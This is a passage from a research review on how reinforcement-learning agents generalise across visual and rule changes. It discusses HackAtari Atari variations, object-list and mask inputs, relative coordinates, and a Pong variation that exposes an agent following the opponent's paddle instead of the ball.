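Four other methods never learned the game, reaching about 1% success in training, so their failures are not evidence about robustness. They were a version of PPO that crops and resizes its images, CURL, DrQ and SVEA. SVEA had done fairly well in Hansen and Wang's control tasks. Cherepanov and colleagues suggest that these methods failed because they shift or rescale the image, which hides how far away the next drop or rise is. The version of PPO with coloured rectangles leaves positions unchanged and learned without trouble, which supports this explanation. The cropping version of PPO is better evidence for it than CURL, DrQ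 and SVEA, because those three also use different learning algorithms from PPO.

*Latent Space Perturbations Improve Visual Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (Zelezetsky, Cherepanov and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same four researchers, examines what a visual change does inside the network. Using a similar platform game, they trained agents with one fixed look, kept the encoder frozen, and recorded its output while they changed the background, added distractors that looked like the agent, or changed the agent's own look.

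The encoder's output is a long list of numbers, but during training it varied mainly along a few directions. Changes in appearance shifted the output mostly along those same directions. The ten directions with the most variation in training accounted for between 85% and 96% of the shift in the average output, depending on the type of change. The part of the network that chooses actions was therefore receiving the same kinds of signal as in training, but at strengths it had not been trained on.

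Their remedy is to supply the practice with noise. During training, they replace the encoder's output z with

ẑ = z + Σᵢ pᵢ · √λᵢ · εᵢ · vᵢ,

where vᵢ is one of the main directions, λᵢ is the variance of the output along it, εᵢ is a random number from a standard normal distribution, and pᵢ sets the strength. Directions in which the output already varies a lot receive more noise. In Lyu and colleagues' terms, this leaves the distance ϱ between the clean and distracted representations alone and makes the policy less sensitive to it.

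The method raised the agents' peak return by up to 20% over ordinary PPO. Agents performed worse with noise of equal size in every direction than with no noise, so the choice of directions matters. The training images never changed, so the agents can't have practised on the new backgrounds or distractors. This makes the result cleaner evidence for the new-values claim than improvements from training on similar images. However, the 20% figure comes from the best noise settings for each test, which differed slightly between tests. The method's advantage also shrank when all the colours were inverted, or when the background, distractors and agent changed together, as these changes moved the output in directions that training had hardly used.

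## Atari games with changed looks and simpler rules

Researchers can test the same trained agent on a recoloured version of an Atari game and on a version with altered rules. This can show whether an agent that copes with a new look also copes with a changed task, which KAGE-Bench can't show.

*HackAtari* (Delfosse, Blüml and colleagues, 2024) introduced a tool for changing how Atari games look and play. The games' source code isn't public, so the tool overwrites values in a game's memory while the game runs. In *Freeway*, where a chicken crosses a busy road, ten memory cells hold the colours of the cars, and setting them to zero turns every car black. Changing other cells stops the cars or makes them drive in step. By 2025 the tool offered more than 224 variations of at least 33 games, with changes to colours, layouts, object behaviour and the reward.

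Many robustness tests make a game harder, so an agent may fail them only because of the added difficulty. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) therefore mostly uses variations meant to be no harder for a person than the original game.

### Thirty-two variations of 17 games

The agents trained only on the original games, and most trained for 200 million frames, or about 926 hours of play at 60 frames per second. They were then tested on 32 variations of 17 games without further training. Six kinds of agent received only pixels: DQN, three related algorithms, PPO and IMPALA. Others received simplified images or lists of objects.

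Atari scores run from tens of points in one game to hundreds of thousands in another, so the study converts each score A into a human-normalised score,

HNS = (A − R) / |H − R|,

where R is the score of random play and H that of an expert, a professional game tester. The researchers averaged the variations of each game first, so that games with many variations would not dominate. They then took the interquartile mean, the average of the middle half of the results.

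A separate measure tracks how much each agent gained or lost:

change = [(M_var − R_var) − (M_orig − R_orig)] / |M_orig − R_orig|,

where M is the player's score and R is again random play, each on the variation or the original. A change of −100% means that the agent has fallen to the level of random play.

Every kind of agent did worse on average on the variations. IMPALA lost more than half its score on 10 of the 15 games that people also played, but it had started so high that its average stayed above expert level. In *Breakout*, for example, it scored 303, about 10.5 times expert level on the normalised scale. When the paddle and ball turned red, its score fell by three-quarters to 76, which was still 2.6 times expert level.

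The expert scores also come from the original games, so "above human level" doesn't mean that IMPALA beat people at the variations. In a version of *Kangaroo* without enemies or falling coconuts, IMPALA scored zero, while novice players averaged 2,431.

It isn't clear why IMPALA held up better than the rest. Blüml and colleagues point to its network in one place and to its training method in another. Their main text gives PPO the same standard network as DQN, but their appendix describes PPO's network as IMPALA-style. If the appendix is right, the network is a less likely explanation, because PPO had a similar one and held up less well.

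The human comparison covered 15 games with one variation each. The final data come from 128 people, eight or nine per game. Each person practised the original game for 10 to 15 minutes, played it for another 15, and then played the variation for 15. Average scores rose from the original to the variation on 13 games and fell on two, *Bank Heist* and *Ms. Pac-Man*.

The table gives a selection of scores on the original game and then on the variation. The first five rows change only colours.

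| Variation | DQN | PPO | IMPALA | Novice players |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*: player red | 92 → −2 | 99 → −1 | 94 → −3 | −3 → −1 |
| *Breakout*: blocks red | 123 → 144 | 391 → 413 | 303 → 247 | – |
| *Breakout*: paddle and ball red | 123 → 4 | 391 → 4 | 303 → 76 | 8 → 10 |
| *Freeway*: cars black | 27 → 10 | 31 → 25 | 33 → 28 | – |
| *River Raid*: new colours | 14,030 → 439 | 16,186 → 368 | 17,421 → 721 | – |
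| *Pong*: opponent often still | 19 → −15 | 18 → −15 | 9 → 6 | −15 → −12 |
| *Freeway*: cars stopped | 27 → 0 | 31 → 8 | 33 → 35 | 18 → 36 |
| *Kangaroo*: no dangers | 9,669 → 19 | 13,525 → 0 | 6,244 → 0 | 460 → 2,431 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*: new maze | 4,232 → 602 | 7,225 → 357 | 3,652 → 631 | 997 → 674 |
| *Space Invaders*: shields moved 3 pixels | 4,173 → 475 | 1,406 → 1,158 | 11,514 → 8,252 | 238 → 287 |

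### New colours and new rules

The five colour changes had very different effects. In *Breakout*, PPO scored as well with red blocks as with the original colours, but lost nearly all of its score when the paddle and ball turned red. This fits the KAGE-Bench result that recolouring does most harm when it affects something the agent needs in order to act. In the recoloured *River Raid*, all three agents in the table scored below random play, which earns about 1,476 points.

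The published scores allow a rough comparison of the two kinds of change. With random play subtracted, the median losses are as follows.

| Kind of change | Variations | DQN | PPO | IMPALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colours only | 5 | 98% | 99% | 75% |
| Behaviour, rules or layout | 19 | 90% | 85% | 63% |

The other eight variations don't fit this comparison. Four are hard to classify. One of these, for example, replaces the hero of *Asterix* with Obelix but also raises the score of random play almost tenfold. Two belong to games without a published random score. The last two are versions of *Bowling*, and the study lists two very different random scores for the original game.

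These medians show that changes that don't affect the task can harm pixel agents' performance as much as changes to the task itself. The researchers tested only five variations and chose them by hand, so the medians don't show that changing colours does more damage than changing rules.

An agent could also cope with simpler rules but not with changed looks. IMPALA kept 90% of its score against the *Pong* opponent that often stands still and did slightly better on *Freeway* with stopped cars, but fell to the level of random play when its boxer was turned red.

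### Following the wrong paddle in *Pong*

In *Pong*, two paddles hit a ball back and forth, and the first side to reach 21 points wins. The built-in opponent moves its paddle up when the ball is above it and down when the ball is below it, so the paddle's height is a good indicator of the ball's height.

Let y_ball, y_opp and y_own be the heights of the ball, the opponent's paddle and the agent's paddle. Two rules then lead to much the same play:

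- move towards the ball, going up if y_ball is above y_own;
- move towards the opponent's level, going up if y_opp is above y_own.

A designer would want the first. The second is a shortcut based on a relation between objects, and ordinary *Pong* does little to discourage it.

The Lazy Enemy variation breaks this relation. While the ball travels towards the agent, the tool keeps resetting the opponent's vertical position to its previous value, so the opponent stands still. It moves normally again once the agent returns the ball. The ball's flight, the scoring and the colours stay the same, and a player who watches the ball can ignore the change. The game should get slightly easier, since the opponent no longer follows the ball while waiting for its return.

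PPO's score fell from 18 to −15, roughly the difference between winning 21–3 and losing 21–6. DQN and three related algorithms also went from winning to losing. Only IMPALA kept winning, with its score falling from 9 to 6.

Recolouring would not have exposed this shortcut. If an agent recognises both paddles and the ball in every colour, and moves towards the opponent's height, new colours don't change its actions or score, because all three heights stay the same. In KAGE-Bench's terms, its state policy π_ξ is the same for every visual setting ξ, so its gap is zero. Training with random colours would not remove the shortcut either, because the opponent would still follow the ball. Lazy Enemy changes the dynamics P(s′ | s, a) instead of the renderer.

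Saliency maps wouldn't have revealed this problem either. For agents like these, they highlight the ball and both paddles, as you would expect if the agent were playing sensibly. They show that an object matters to the network but not how the network uses it.

### Lists of objects

If training on pixels leads agents to learn visual shortcuts, one remedy is to use an object-based agent, which instead receives a list of the objects on screen with their types and positions. In the Atari studies, this list often comes directly from the game's memory. It doesn't normally include colour, so recolouring the game leaves the agent's input unchanged, as with Huang's perfect class maps.

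In the 2025 results, two agents that used object lists scored 87 and 51 in *Boxing*, and scored the same when the player turned red. Turning the cars black in *Freeway* did not change their scores either. When the cars were stopped, one agent's score fell from 31 to 0, while the other's rose from 30 to 41. Removing the visual shortcut made both agents robust to new colours, but one failed when the game became easier.

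SCoBots, which choose actions with decision trees built on properties of the objects, had the smallest average loss in the study, 20%. One drawback is a lower starting score, which also leaves fewer points to lose. In ordinary *Breakout*, the two list-based agents averaged 38 and 21, while PPO averaged 391.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning via Object-Centric Attention*, Blüml, Derstroff and colleagues (2025) compared a list of objects with several kinds of mask, which blank out everything in the image except the objects. Object masks keep each object's own pixels, binary masks replace each object with a white box, and class masks give each type of object its own shade.

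| Input | Ordinary *Pong* | Lazy Enemy | Opponent hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full image | 21 | −4 | – |
| Object masks | 21 | 20 | 21 |
| Binary masks | 21 | 11 | 21 |
| Class masks | 21 | 8 | 21 |
| Object list | 21 | −21 | −21 |

The agent that received a list of numbers, the cleanest input, lost every point. The list gives the opponent's height and the ball's height in the same form, so the format doesn't steer the agent towards using the ball's. On the screen, the ball comes close to the agent's paddle and bounces off it, while the opponent stays on the far side. The researchers suggest that masks help because an image network works with neighbouring pixels.

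Across the games tested, agents with masks handled new looks well but handled changes in the game's behaviour much less reliably. Masks can also hide something the task needs. In Linear River, a version of *River Raid*, the masks blank out the river, so the agents can't see its banks. Agents with masks scored between about 2,700 and 2,930, while the agent with the full image scored 6,689.

### Positions relative to the player

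A 2026 follow-up traces some of the trouble with lists to their coordinates. Derstroff, Blüml and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing Object-Centric Reinforcement Learning*, replaced each object's position on the screen, p_i, with its position relative to an anchor, usually the player's character:

Δp_i = p_i − p_anchor.

Moving the whole scene by b doesn't change the relative positions, because (p_i + b) − (p_anchor + b) = p_i − p_anchor. The agent therefore needs to learn only once what to do about a reward five pixels to its right, rather than separately for each part of the screen.

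Agents were trained on 13 games, with five seeds each, and tested on ten HackAtari variations. A separate test moved the picture within its frame without changing the game. The table gives the share of performance lost, again as an interquartile mean.

| Agent | HackAtari variations | Moved picture |
|---|---|---|
| Pixels, PPO | 7% | 88% |
| Screen positions, simple network | 62% | 44% |
| Screen positions, transformer | 30% | 50% |
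| Relative positions, simple network | 7% | 5% |
| Relative positions, transformer | 4% | about 1% |

The pixel agent also had one kind of robustness without the other. It lost very little performance on the altered games, but nearly all of it when the same game appeared slightly off-centre.

The 7% figure from the 2026 study may differ from the large losses in the 2025 study partly because the two tests used mostly different variations. None of the ten variations in 2026 only changed colours, and several were mild. The 7% is also an interquartile mean, which can leave out total failures. The pixel agent's score fell from 3,907 to 466 in a new *Ms. Pac-Man* maze and from 285 to 46 when the ice floes in *Frostbite* moved. The transformer with relative positions did no better in the new maze, where its score fell from 2,449 to 214.

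In *Pong* with the opponent hidden, both agents with screen positions fell from 18 to about −20. Those with relative positions held their scores, and so did the pixel agent, at 17. The pixel agent's result complicates the claim that such agents depend on the opponent. This may be because hiding the opponent removes a cue, whereas Lazy Enemy makes the cue misleading. An agent might follow the opponent when it can see one and the ball when it can't, like the agent in the earlier example that goes by outline only when nothing is red. Researchers could test this by giving the same trained agent both variations, but Derstroff and colleagues did not use Lazy Enemy.

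Agents given relative positions could still use the shortcut in principle, because the list still includes the opponent's height. The paper doesn't explain why its agents didn't rely on it.

The researchers also built a game called Tag, in which the agent chases one moving target among distractors. The transformer with relative positions, trained with five distractors, made about 22 catches per episode whether the test had none, one, five or ten. It handled new numbers of distractors well, but the list labels each object as target or distractor, so the agent never had to tell look-alikes apart. That was the hard part for the person-tracking agents and the simulated walkers. The choice of anchor mattered far more, as catches fell to 0.7 per episode when positions were measured from a distractor instead of the player.

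### Easier for people, unfamiliar to agents

A critic could say that the game is simpler only to people, who know that a parked car is safer than a moving one. An agent that has never seen *Freeway*'s cars stand still doesn't know this, so it may fail because the input is unfamiliar rather than because it learned a shortcut.

The results on *Kangaroo* support the critic. The agents had earned their points largely by punching monkeys, and the version without dangers has no monkeys. The remaining points come from climbing to the baby kangaroo and collecting fruit. In Delfosse and colleagues' earlier experiments, PPO scored zero on this version even when it trained on nothing else. The simplification removed the rewards that PPO could find, so a score of zero there is weak evidence that misleading cues caused the failure.

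*Pong* is much better evidence. In the same experiments, PPO trained on the ordinary game scored 16.0 there and −12.6 on Lazy Enemy. When trained on Lazy Enemy it scored 18.1, so the altered game was not too hard for it. The ball moves as it does in the ordinary game, so a policy that depended only on the ball and its own paddle would have kept its score. The original policy must therefore have depended on the opponent in some way. This doesn't prove that the agent was following the opponent exactly, since an unusually placed paddle might have disrupted the network in another way.

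The human data support the label "simpler" less strongly than they appear to, because everyone played the variation last, after up to half an hour on the original, and practice alone could have raised their scores. A group that played the original in both sessions would show how much practice helps. In *Pong*, novices lost by about as much on the variation as on the original (−12.2 against −15.2, with widely overlapping confidence intervals), and PPO's −15 on the variation is not far below their score.

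Blüml and colleagues picked the 15 games partly because most agents did worse on them, so the human comparison shows that such failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. The full set of 32 is better for estimating that, although it isn't a random sample either. The researchers add that the variations have no common scale of difficulty, which makes losses on different variations hard to compare.

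### Agents that were never asked to generalise

The other main objection is that the study unfairly compares specialised agents with people who have years of experience of balls, roads and other games, and then faults the agents. The agents trained on one fixed game, with one opponent that always followed the ball. The reward did not favour the ball over the opponent, just as it did not favour the line over the gem in the maze experiments.

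That criticism of the study's title is fair, and the paper limits "intelligence" to adapting to simplifications of this kind. But the conclusion about testing still holds, because an agent scoring 18 in *Pong* could have been following either of two policies, and only changing the opponent's behaviour could show which.

If the fixed game is to blame, training on varied games should help. The evidence so far is thin. When PPO trained directly on a variation, its score usually recovered:

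| Variation | Trained and tested on original | Trained on original, tested on variation | Trained and tested on variation |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Boxing*, one arm only | 90.9 | 1.9 | 82.2 |
| *Freeway*, cars one colour | 31.4 | 24.6 | 32.7 |
| *Ms. Pac-Man*, new maze | 2,312 | 456 | 2,228 |
| *Space Invaders*, no shields | 724 | 496 | 1,181 |

The last column is a same-distribution test. It shows that PPO can learn each variation, but not that training on several would help it play a new one. Testing that would require training an agent on, say, three versions of *Freeway* and testing it on a fourth. To address this report's question, the experiment would also need one group of agents trained on varied colours and another on varied traffic, with both tested on each kind of change.

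Such experiments are becoming faster to run. In *JAXtari*, Delfosse, Emunds and colleagues (2026) rewrote more than 45 Atari games so that researchers can edit the rules directly and train PPO for 100 million steps in under an hour on one graphics processor. HackAtari can change only what a game keeps in memory, but the rewritten games also allow changes such as moving the ladders in *Kangaroo*. PPO agents trained on 15 unmodified games again lost performance on most modifications, including swapped character images that did not affect play. Because some modifications alter the best strategy, the team recommends reporting visual changes, changed dynamics, changed rewards and simplifications separately. They also suggest randomising both looks and dynamics during training, but give no results for agents trained that way.

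Models with broad prior knowledge might also cope with these changes, since they might know that parked cars are harmless, but they don't yet play well enough for the comparison to be informative. According to *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), PPO still ranks first on 14 of the 16 Atari games where a benchmark compares it with vision-language models.
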